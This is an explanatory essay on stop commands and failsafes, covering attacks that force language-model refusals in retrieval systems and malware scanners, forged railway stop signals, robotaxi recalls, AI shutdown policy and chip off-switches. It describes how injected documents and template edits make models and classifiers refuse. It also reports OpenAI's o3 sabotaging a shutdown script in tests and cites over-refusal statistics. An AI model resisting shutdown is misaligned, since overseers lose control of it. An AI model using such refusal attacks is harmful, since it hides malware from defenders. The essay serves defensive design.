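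In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested whether adding a single document could stop such a system from answering a particular question. They took 100 questions from each of two public datasets, one containing 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and the other 8.8 million web documents. The system retrieved five documents per question, so the added "blocker" document usually appeared with four genuine ones. They refined each blocker automatically using the system's replies, without knowing which model the system used. They counted a blocker as successful only if the system answered the question without the blocker but failed to answer with it.

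Across six small and medium-sized open models, the blockers prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of these questions, and the system never retrieved the blockers for any other question. The researchers aimed for three kinds of reply: that the answer would be unsafe, that it would be misleading, or that the documents did not contain enough information. Only the first is a safety refusal, so the figures partly measure how readily a model says it doesn't know. Any of the three would work for someone trying to hide bad reviews. A user is also less likely to notice something wrong with a refusal than with a false answer, because models often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

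The blockers rarely worked on models other than the one they were tuned on. Their success rate was never above 19% on the other five models, or above 13% on eight larger or commercial models. The researchers also tuned blockers directly against three commercial models, and these stopped 10% of the questions on GPT-4o and 30% on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These figures are very rough because there were only ten questions per model.

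Shafran and colleagues also found that models with better safety scores could be easier to stop from answering. Llama-2-7B had the best score for avoiding toxic text and was the most vulnerable to blockers. This is plausible, since an adversary can exploit a model's readiness to refuse. But their main comparison covered only three models, and rankings from several other safety benchmarks had no clear relationship with vulnerability.

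In a follow-up, *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) specifically set out to trigger safety refusals. They added documents containing the kind of request that developers train models to refuse. With one such document per question, they stopped the models from answering between 25% and 97% of the questions, depending on the dataset and which of the eight models they tested. For GPT-4, the figure was 79% on one dataset and about 25% on the other two. They did not have to tune the documents to a particular model, probably because developers train most models to refuse the same things.

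The two teams got different results from some of the same defences:

| Defence | Shafran and colleagues | Suo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the user's question | Success fell to 2–16% | Little effect, and success sometimes rose |
| Retrieve more documents | Success fell, but to no lower than 26% | Success rose |
| Filter out unnatural text | Worked well | Detected most of the added text |

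Filtering out unnatural text worked best in both studies. The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In the 2024 study, perplexity averaged about 16 for ordinary documents and about 291 for blockers. Both teams expected that an adversary could evade the filter by writing more natural text. Even without an attack, rewording questions caused between 5% and 14% of them to lose their answer and a similar number to gain one.

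Shafran and colleagues also tested two ways of training a model to separate its instructions from the documents it reads. StruQ reduced the success of blockers that contained a plain order to refuse, but most automatically tuned blockers worked better than before. SecAlign also trains the model to avoid the replies an attacker wants. In a test with 20 questions, it cut the tuned blockers' success rates from 25–60% to 5–20%. So teaching a model to ignore orders in documents isn't enough if a document can cause a refusal without giving an order.

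Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers as well as models, and assumed instead that the adversary could alter the template that a user's software adds to every request, for instance through a flaw in the program or by tricking the user into installing a bad template. They searched for short, innocent-looking additions that would make a safeguard reject harmless questions about mathematics, programming and other subjects. With full access to the inner workings of Llama Guard 3, they found additions of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of requests. The success rate on Llama Guard 3 was about 20 percentage points higher than on the first Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers had not been testing for this weakness.

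Without that access the attack was weaker, and on GPT-4o it blocked fewer than 16% of requests. The researchers attributed GPT-4o's resistance to better reasoning but did not test this. An adversary who can change files on someone's computer can do worse things than cause refusals, but Zhang and colleagues answer that a stream of refusals is harder to trace than a program that crashes.

In tests, two existing defences made the forced-refusal attack less successful but ruined the classifier. It then caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of the safe ones.

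*Acoda* (2026), a smaller experiment, is closer to the Hades case, although its purpose was to protect code from unwanted analysis. It tested whether adding risky-looking material to a program would make a model refuse to analyse it. The researchers added the material to ten samples and asked two small coding models to analyse each sample three times. Each model refused in some of its 30 attempts, but fewer than half. An attacker relying on this method would often fail, though someone who publishes dozens of packages may need only a few to get through.

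Most of the models in these experiments are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the cause of the problem remains, because Anthropic's current classifiers still read everything the model reads.

### Who is at fault

One view of these cases is that models refuse too often. Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that models turned down 43.8% of legitimate requests for help securing computer systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Attackers can choose tools that do not refuse, so refusals mainly burden defenders. On this view, Hades merely exploited an existing fault, because a competent analyst would recognise the weapons text as a trick and carry on.

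Others instead blame the software around the model. Frichette calls the test phrase "not a vulnerability in Claude itself" and describes an integration risk that arises when developers feed untrusted text to a model without precautions. Socket's researchers blamed "weak pipelines" for the exposure to Hades. A scanner that approves a file because the model refused to read it would also approve files whenever the model was offline.

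The test phrase gives little support to the first view, because Claude refused by design, not out of excessive caution. It doesn't fully support the second view either, because Anthropic chose to let the phrase work in any text Claude read. Anthropic also later fixed the problem for everyone at once, whereas each developer could protect only their own software.

Hades supports both views. Refusing to analyse malware because it contains irrelevant text is a mistake, like a car stopping for a box beside the road. But the mistake is hard to fix, because if a classifier ignored dangerous requests inside files, people would have an obvious place to put them. It would be safer to consider what the model is being asked to produce. A scanner needs to give only a verdict and a short reason, which wouldn't help someone build a weapon, so a system limited to that output could tolerate more alarming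 input than a general chatbot.

Even a much better classifier would sometimes refuse wrongly, so the surrounding software has to handle refusals safely whichever view is right. Its developers can make it do so without waiting for a better model.

### Handling a refusal

The first precaution is to treat outside text as data. For malware scanning, WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) recommends running conventional tools before the language model and labelling the file's contents as evidence, not as instructions. Olejnik likewise advises developers to keep untrusted text out of the channels that carry instructions. Labelling the text helps the model, but a separate classifier may still react to the same words.

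Developers can also limit how much one bad document disrupts. The account of the Wikipedia incident suggests fetching web pages in a separate process, so that a failure there does not stop the main one. Olejnik recommends isolating the items in a batch from one another, so that a refusal on one of 100 files does not prevent the system from checking the rest.

When a refusal occurs, the software should record the item as "not analysed", never as "clean". Olejnik calls this "assessment incomplete" and advises checking the item another way, such as with a method that does not use a language model. Developers can easily get this wrong, because Anthropic's system returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, not an error. In a batch of requests, a refused item is marked "succeeded". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that developers should discard any partial answer, since an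 incomplete analysis may contain the reassuring part but omit the warning.

Refusals that the model writes itself are harder to recognise. Shafran and colleagues had to use a second language model to judge whether a reply answered the question, because refusals varied so much in wording. One refusal about a television series was much closer to the correct answer than to the standard refusal they were aiming for. A scanner can avoid this problem by requiring the model to give its verdict in a fixed format and treating any other reply as not analysed. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a file gets through only after a decision to allow it.

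When attackers hide malware by adding text that makes a model refuse to analyse it, the refusal can help to find the malware. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 packages, of which 20 are malicious, and the model refuses to analyse 50 harmless packages and 10 malicious ones. If the software counts refusals as clean, it lets those 10 malicious packages through. If it holds all 60 for another check, one in six of the held packages is malicious, compared with one in 500 overall.

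Before retrying, the software should remove the text that caused the refusal, because it will probably cause another. Switching to another model may avoid the refusal, but Anthropic warns that a user who switches back may be refused again if the original request is still in the conversation. If the software cannot tell which passage was responsible, it can clear the whole conversation, though the user then loses useful context. A scanner must keep the original file intact for the other tools, since the text that caused the refusal is itself evidence.

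Operators also need to track refusals separately, as Anthropic advises developers to do, because monitoring that counts only errors will miss them. Frichette recommends an alert when refusals rise suddenly and quarantine for sessions with repeated refusals. Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many failed requests to inspect the whole system by hand, including the templates. An alert for rising refusals might have shortened the twelve-hour search in the Wikipedia case, particularly if the log had also recorded which page the agent fetched just before each refusal.

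## Stop commands and who is able to send them

In the cases so far, a car or a language model stopped because of something it sensed or read. Other failsafes require a person's order, as when a signaller halts the trains on a line or an engineer shuts down a program. People need to be able to give that order quickly. Factories fit dangerous machines with large red buttons so that anyone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers can stop the machine without a password or a manager's permission.

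A prankster has to walk up to the machine to press the stop button, and other people will probably notice. A radio command has no such check, because the sender may be out of sight and unknown. The designer then has to balance the risk of the system obeying someone who has no right to stop it against the risk of it ignoring someone who does.

### Three railways

On Poland's railways, any train or trackside post can halt all trains within a small radius by sending a stop signal over a fully analogue radio system, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023). A driver who sees a tree across the line can therefore warn everyone nearby at once. But the system has no authentication, so a receiver cannot distinguish a driver's signal from an outsider's.

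Over a weekend in August 2023, outsiders used the signal to halt 20 passenger and freight trains, disrupting traffic for hours. They also broadcast the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. The operator said that passengers were in no danger and that only train operations were affected. Police arrested two men, and a senior security official said the sabotage was in support of Russia. Western weapons reach Ukraine over Polish tracks, so even a few hours' delay could help an enemy.

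The problem probably predated the August attack. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a state audit of disruption from unauthorised stop signals between 2020 and 2023. After the attack, Poland's remedy was a plan to move mostly to encrypted, authenticated digital radio by 2025.

In the United States, the weak point is a radio link between a train's locomotive and a device at its rear. The device reports on the back of the train and can apply the brakes there on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on the flaw, CVE-2025-1727. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The risk of brake failure makes this flaw more serious than Poland's, where a forged signal could only stop trains.

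CISA calls the link's authentication weak, while SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* says there is none. Both descriptions are understandable, because the link relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect whether interference has garbled it. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for their own message, so a correct checksum doesn't show who sent it.

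The industry had known about the flaw for two decades. According to SecurityWeek, someone first reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. The researcher Neil Smith found it independently in 2012, as did Eric Reuter in 2018. Smith says the association wanted proof from outside the laboratory, which was hard to provide without endangering a train. When the *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings in 2016, the association called it inaccurate. The 2025 advisory came only after Smith resubmitted his work in 2024.

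People still disagree about the danger. Smith says an attacker could control the brakes cheaply from far away, and even shut down the whole national network. Chris Butera of CISA replied that widespread attacks were unlikely because an attacker would need access to the rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. In its advisory, CISA rates the complexity of an attack as low, which fits poorly with Butera's reply, but it also says that nobody can exploit the flaw remotely and that it knows of no attacks. A local attack therefore seems plausible, and a national shutdown seems much less plausible.

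Fixing the link requires new equipment. About 70,000 devices need upgrading, and the industry expected to start in 2026. No manufacturer can fix the link alone because several build to the same standard. During the changeover, new devices must still accept the old commands to work with locomotives that have not yet been upgraded, which leaves those devices vulnerable.

Taiwan's high-speed railway did protect its alarm, but on 5 April 2026 a 23-year-old student, identified only as Lin, allegedly imitated a station employee's radio and sent the highest-priority alarm. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reports that he got through seven layers of verification and that the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years. Most sources say four trains stopped, though some say three. The Taipei Times reported that services resumed after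 20 minutes, whereas The Next Web says the whole disruption lasted 48 minutes.

heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* reports that the details of how Lin got in are unclear or undisclosed, and that observers suspect the encryption was missing or outdated. Crystal Tu, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told the publication Domino Theory that he had probably obtained the radio system's settings instead of breaking its cryptography. If Tu is right, the system was protected, but someone had shared the settings needed to access it. Police arrested a second man on suspicion of supplying the settings to Lin, and he said he had got them from someone online.

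Control centre staff radioed the sender to check the alarm, but he gave contradictory answers and switched off his radio. An inspection of the railway's own radios then showed that the alarm had come from outside, and police used the system's logs and street cameras to trace it to Lin. The government ordered a one-month audit of railway communications, and the country's other rail operators began reviewing theirs.

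### What authentication and new keys can fix

The usual way to authenticate a command is to attach a tag that only someone with the key can calculate. Let m be the message and K a key that the sender and receiver share. The sender calculates a tag

t = F(K, m)

and transmits m and t together. The receiver repeats the calculation and obeys only if it gets the same tag. The function F can be public. Without K, someone who has studied F and recorded thousands of earlier messages still cannot calculate the tag for a new one. This would prevent an outsider from composing a stop command, as happened in Poland.

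An authentication tag does not prevent anyone from recording a genuine command and playing it back a week later, because the tag on the recording is still correct. To prevent this, the sender can add a number that goes up with every message, and calculate the tag from the secret key, the command and the number. The receiver remembers the highest number it has accepted and ignores any message whose number is not higher. The time of day can serve the same purpose if all the clocks agree. Alternatively, the receiver can send a fresh random number for the sender to include in the tag calculation, but this takes an extra exchange of messages and is awkward when one person needs to stop 20 trains at once.

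Changing the key limits the damage when somebody steals it. If a railway changes its keys every year and a theft is equally likely on any day, a stolen key works for six months on average. Without changes, it works for as long as the system runs. In Taiwan, if the reports are right, a key copied soon after the line opened in 2007 would still have worked in 2026. Kerckhoffs insisted that keys be replaceable, but he also doubted that people would replace them on time.

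Changing the keys does little against a continuing leak, since whoever leaked the old ones can leak the new ones. Giving each radio its own key helps more, because the operator can cancel a lost radio's key without changing the others and can see in the log whose key the sender used.

A real station employee with a valid radio can send a false alarm, by mistake or out of malice. It will pass every check, because none of the checks establishes that there is an emergency.

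Authentication can also cause harm, because it will sometimes reject a genuine command. A radio may have missed the last key change, or the person who sees the danger may not have a radio with a key. Suppose a railway gets 100 genuine emergency stops a year and 20 forged ones, and that ignoring a genuine stop is 1,000 times as bad as obeying a forged one. If authentication blocks every forgery but rejects one genuine stop in 1,000, the railway loses a genuine stop every ten years on average, which is five times as bad as obeying all the forgeries over that time. Authentication would do more good than harm only if it rejected fewer than one genuine stop in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Poland's open signal was a reasonable choice when few people could imitate it, and why a railway that adds authentication must distribute keys very reliably.

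A railway can avoid part of this trade-off by limiting how far an unauthenticated command reaches. Anyone on board can pull a train's emergency handle, but that stops only one train. Poland's stop signal has a small radius, which limited how many trains each transmission could stop. A railway could require a key for commands that stop the whole network and let anyone send local ones. The control centre can also obey a doubtful alarm first and question the sender afterwards, so that a forged alarm delays trains for minutes instead of hours.

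### When losing contact causes a stop

If trains run until they receive a stop command, an adversary who cannot forge commands may still be able to block a genuine one by jamming the radio with interference. To prevent this, designers can have the control centre send an authenticated "carry on" message at regular intervals and make each train stop if none arrives within T seconds. An adversary can then use jamming only to stop a train, not to keep it moving.

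| Rule for the train | Forging without the key | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on any stop signal | Causes a stop | Blocks a genuine stop |
| Stop only on an authenticated signal | Has no effect | Blocks a genuine stop |
| Stop on an authenticated signal or on loss of contact | Has no effect | Causes a stop |

A jammer can interfere under any rule, and better cryptography does not help, because jamming requires no key. The last rule is usually the best where standing still is safe, since an unwanted stop does less harm than a blocked one. It also makes the adversary's work harder. A forger needs to transmit only for a moment, and a control centre that accepts the message may pass it on to distant trains. A jammer affects only receivers within range and has to keep transmitting throughout the disruption, which gives the police time to find the source.

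A train at 300 km/h covers about 83 metres a second, so after losing contact it travels some 400 metres before it begins to brake if T is 5 seconds, and 2.5 kilometres if T is 30 seconds. A short T makes the train safer in a real emergency, but it causes more stops from ordinary interference and lets a jammer stop the train with a shorter burst.

A system can respond to lost contact without stopping completely. US federal brake rules require a train that can no longer apply its rear brakes by radio to slow to 30 miles an hour until the link works again. The train keeps moving, so someone who jams the link delays the train but doesn't block the line.

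### Orders that a driverless car failed to keep following

A police officer directing traffic by hand also sends stop commands, and drivers have to obey them with no authentication beyond a uniform. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one was for cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that each recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently Waymo's whole fleet.

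The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The news reports do not explain what the software did next. The most likely explanation is that the car stopped treating the order as binding once it could no longer see the officer. It apparently failed open, unlike a train that fails closed by stopping when it loses contact.

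Waymo had made a similar mistake before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In both cases the cars recognised the command but stopped obeying it before the person or vehicle that gave it had withdrawn it.

The obvious remedy is to keep a stop order in force until someone lifts it, even if a lorry hides the officer from view. But the car would then stay stopped if the officer finished work and left without waving it on. It would need another way to find out that the order had ended, such as seeing the traffic lights return to normal and other drivers obey them, or asking a remote operator to look.

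Waymo finished updating the software for hand-directed junctions on 6 November, before it filed the recall, but this does not prove that the cars now behave correctly. In November 2026 NHTSA also began investigating whether the earlier school-bus update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo installed it.

Neither recall involved an impostor, but Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. The car's response should depend on the order, because obeying a false "stop" usually delays it by a few minutes, while obeying a false "go" may send it into crossing traffic. It makes sense for a car to stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, but to require better evidence before it crosses on red, such as a police car at the junction and other traffic moving the same way. Robbers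 and harassers who block robotaxis could still stop them, as they can now.

A direct line between the police and the company would help officers prove their identity, but they may not have time to use it. On the day Waymo finished the update, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back freeway traffic while clearing debris. Officers had to block the car with their cruisers. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

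The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts eight cases of a Waymo entering one between 1 October and 6 November. A few days after a software update meant to reduce the problem, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Protesters can immobilise Waymo's cars with a traffic cone, yet the cars have also driven past cones that road crews put out to protect themselves. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime.

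### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop command for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a program that ranks job applications does not need the same button as one that controls a water supply.

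The article gives this power to the assigned overseers and not to the public, but it does not specify how the system should recognise them. That falls under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A forged stop command seems to be such an attempt. A provider could meet both duties with a button in a locked control room or a remote command that carries an authentication tag.

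These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law that entered into force days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

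Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. The amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, still exempts products covered by a list of older safety laws from all but a few of the Act's articles. The list includes the laws on cars, aircraft and railways. The legislators intend each industry's own rules to take over the AI requirements, and they have now moved factory machinery to this list too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the change, explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, which should apply by August 2028.

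### Whose order a model should obey

A language model can receive a stop command from the company that made it, a business that builds a product on it, the person typing, or a stranger whose web page it reads. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should treat these sources.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally relies on good judgment rather than strict rules, but it puts especially high priority on not undermining human oversight. It lists three kinds of principal, or those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. If an appropriate principal tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude may object openly but must not resist by lying, sabotaging or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Claude should treat instructions inside a document or search result as information, not as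 orders.

Under the constitution, Claude should also examine a request to unlock unusual behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful. An unverified message in Anthropic's name is therefore more likely to make Claude stop than to make it drop a restriction. A car that stops for anyone but needs good evidence to cross on red follows the same reasoning. Both are vulnerable to someone who only wants to interrupt their work, since that takes very little proof of identity.

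According to the document, if someone has stolen the model or taken control of it illegitimately, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but should still not resist being shut down. This lets a thief switch off a stolen copy, but that adds almost no risk because the thief could cut the power anyway. The alternative would be a model that resists shutdown whenever it judges the order illegitimate, and its judgment might be wrong.

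OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, ranks instructions in a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. Web pages, files and the output of other programs have no authority by default. The document forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown evasion as goals of their own. Its September 2025 version also requires a shutdown timer when a model works independently, so the work must end at an agreed time or condition unless someone renews it. This loss-of-contact stop works even if nobody notices a problem or manages to send a command, but anyone who can prevent the renewal can end the work.

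Both documents describe what the companies want, but training does not guarantee it. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script in tests, even after being told to allow the shutdown. A model also has no reliable way to check who wrote a sentence. The Wikipedia agent described earlier stopped because a classifier responded to a stranger's comment, regardless of who the model thought was entitled to stop it.

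Operators should use ordinary software outside the model to authenticate stop commands and carry them out, rather than rely on the model for either. This software can check the operator's key, end the agent's program and cancel its passwords for other systems. The model's willingness to stop is then a second safeguard, most useful for small interruptions, such as a user saying "wait, not that file", where asking for a key would be unreasonable.

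### Off-switches in AI chips

Some policymakers want a stop command in the hardware itself. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month, was narrower. As introduced, it required exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would reveal smuggling but would not disable the chips.

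Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, objected in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, and that it would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which it would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the project failed.

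Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there, and Chinese customers were unlikely to buy chips that Washington could disable. That motive does not make the security argument wrong. A key that could stop millions of chips would be far more valuable to an enemy than the key to one railway's alarm. Hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on the same chips, so one theft could affect them all at once.

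Supporters of hardware controls reply that a publicly documented mechanism is not a backdoor, and that phone owners already accept remote locking as a protection against theft. Reber pointed out that phone owners control that feature and can choose not to use it. This difference matters because an export control is meant to work against the owner's wishes. A stronger reply is that chips already depend on keys their manufacturer holds. Many chips run only firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls them) with the manufacturer's digital signature, so a thief with the signing key could already do great damage. An off-switch would add to an existing risk, although it would also give governments and criminals a new reason to try to get the keys.

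Some designs have no remote switch. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, discusses chips that need a licence which the authorities renew periodically. The same year, James Petrie worked out a version in which the chip checks a signed licence without an internet connection. No one can stop such a chip instantly by sending it a message, but it stops when its licence runs out. An adversary who blocks renewals for long enough can therefore shut down honest users, a weakness shared by every loss-of-contact stop. Longer licences give those users more time to sort out a problem but also give smugglers more time to use the chips.

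Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against a remote command that works immediately on every chip. It is weaker against licences that expire at different times for different owners, because no single message could stop every chip and operators would have some warning. It hardly applies to location checks that cannot disable a chip, although owners may still object to those on privacy grounds.

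## When stopping is the safe state and when it is not

Authentication keeps outsiders from forging a stop command, but it cannot keep them from triggering the failsafe by standing in front of a car or jamming a radio. Designers should therefore expect someone to force the failsafe eventually, and choose the fallback state accordingly. They can test a fallback state by assuming an adversary can cause it at will, then asking whom it would harm and what the adversary would gain.

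This forced-fallback test can give a different answer from an ordinary safety analysis, which deals with faults that strike at random. Suppose a car might stop at any of n places on its route. A fault stops it at place i with probability pᵢ, and a stop there does harm hᵢ. The average harm from a random stop is

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

An adversary who chooses where the car stops can cause the largest harm, hᵢ, every time. Suppose the car is equally likely to stop at any of 1,000 places, of which 999 are harmless and one is a level crossing. The average harm is then a thousandth of the harm at the crossing. That average might be acceptable, but an adversary who always chooses the crossing does a thousand times as much harm. Programming the car to clear a crossing before it stops would affect only one random stop in 1,000, but it would remove the only harmful place the adversary could choose.

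An adversary may benefit most from a stop somewhere other than where it would do the most harm. A robber would prefer to force a stop on a quiet street with no witnesses, even though the stop itself endangers nobody. The test therefore has to cover what the adversary gains as well as the harm the stop causes.

Some machines can still be dangerous after they stop. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. Three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

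### How a car brings itself to a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and brake for themselves while a driver stays in the seat. It allows speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

When the system can no longer continue, it asks the driver to take over. It must do so immediately if it detects a fault or an unforeseen event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a lorry. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. The request must become more insistent within four seconds.

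If the driver still does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". After a severe failure this can start at once, but otherwise it can start no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must stop in the area that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". A car that can change lanes by itself may head for the hard shoulder, usually after waiting three seconds. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.

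A car that keeps a speed of 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds between the first warning and the start of the manoeuvre. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres, so the car stops more than half a kilometre from where the warning began.

The delay also protects against adversaries who try to force the car to stop. Someone who confuses the car's sensors may trigger a request for the driver to take over, but an attentive driver will take the wheel and the car will not stop. The adversary can force a stop only if the driver fails to respond or the system classes the fault as severe.

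After the stop, the system turns off and the hazard lights stay on. The car must not move away without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again. This prevents the car from setting off by itself when the apparent danger passes. It also means a driver who has fallen ill remains wherever the car stopped until help comes.

Regulation 157 also requires that cyberattacks not make the system less effective, which manufacturers demonstrate by complying with UN Regulation No. 155, the general rules on vehicle cybersecurity. Regulation 155 lists threats such as forged satellite-navigation messages and denial of service. Under Regulation 157, manufacturers must also guard against tampering and foreseeable misuse by the driver, and magnetic or electrical fields must not impair the system. These clauses protect the car's electronics and software, but they do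 not help when somebody leaves a real obstacle in the lane, because the electronics then work correctly and the car still stops.

### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted rules for vehicles that may have no driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. A matching global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country then starts the process of bringing the global regulation into national law, or gives notice that it cannot (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

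Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the text on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected it to take effect in about a month.

The new rules require a vehicle to reach a "mitigated risk condition" in specified circumstances, but they do not prescribe how it gets there or where it ends up. Under draft guidance summarized in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

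A vehicle that leaves the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not someone is ready to take over. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, corrected some confusion during drafting over whether a vehicle with nobody ready to take over could meet a lower standard.

The regulations rely less on fixed tests than on a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could include the forced-fallback test in its safety case by working out what a stop at the worst place on a route would do, but the published summaries describe no requirement to do so.

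Forced stops could also go unreported. Manufacturers have to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), another drafting paper, pointed out that they need not report one that reaches that condition in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. A car that an adversary forced to stop on a level crossing could therefore count as having reached the condition, and the manufacturer would not have to report it unless the stop led to a crash or another reportable event.

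### From "minimised" to "mitigated"

The older term, "minimal risk condition", implied a lower risk than a car can always achieve. In January 2020 the British standards body defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June its definition referred only to reducing the risk of a crash, as BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records. A UN working group had meanwhile chosen "minimal" over "minimum" for the manoeuvre, because what the car does has to depend on road conditions and the best solution available, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020).

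The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) identified a remaining ambiguity in the term. It could mean the state a car can reach given all its limitations, including faults in the driving system itself, or the state people should expect from a car whose driving system has no such limitations. Suppose a car passes an empty hard shoulder but cannot steer onto it because its software has failed. Stopping in the lane is then the best state the car can reach, but it falls short of the state people should expect.

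According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in parts of the new rules in May 2026. They probably preferred "mitigated" because it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, which describes a car stopped in a live traffic lane more accurately than "minimal" does.

The ambiguity matters more when an adversary causes the fault. If designers judge the fallback by what a damaged system can still achieve, an attacker can lower the standard by doing more damage. Regulation 157 lists system failures among the circumstances that determine the safest achievable stop, so a car that an attacker has disabled may comply by stopping in its lane. If designers had to judge the car by the expected condition instead, they would have to ask why one attack could keep it from reaching a safer place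 to stop.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or off the road

The international standard ISO 23793-1 separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and sets out when a car may change from one type to the other, as ISO (2024) describes. The draft UN guidance adds places off the highway. Each option gives a different result under the forced-fallback test:

| Where the car stops | Whom the stop endangers | What an adversary gains |
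|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Its passengers and people in vehicles behind | A blocked road |
| On the shoulder | Its passengers, especially if they get out beside fast traffic | A stranded car, but the road stays open |
| Off the road | Few people, unless the place is isolated | Usually only a delay |

A car should therefore normally pull off the road if it can. But pulling off requires more working equipment than stopping in its lane, and the car has to drive further while something may be wrong with it. It needs brakes and some idea of where the lane goes to stop there, but to reach the shoulder it must also detect vehicles beside and behind it, including fast ones approaching from a distance.

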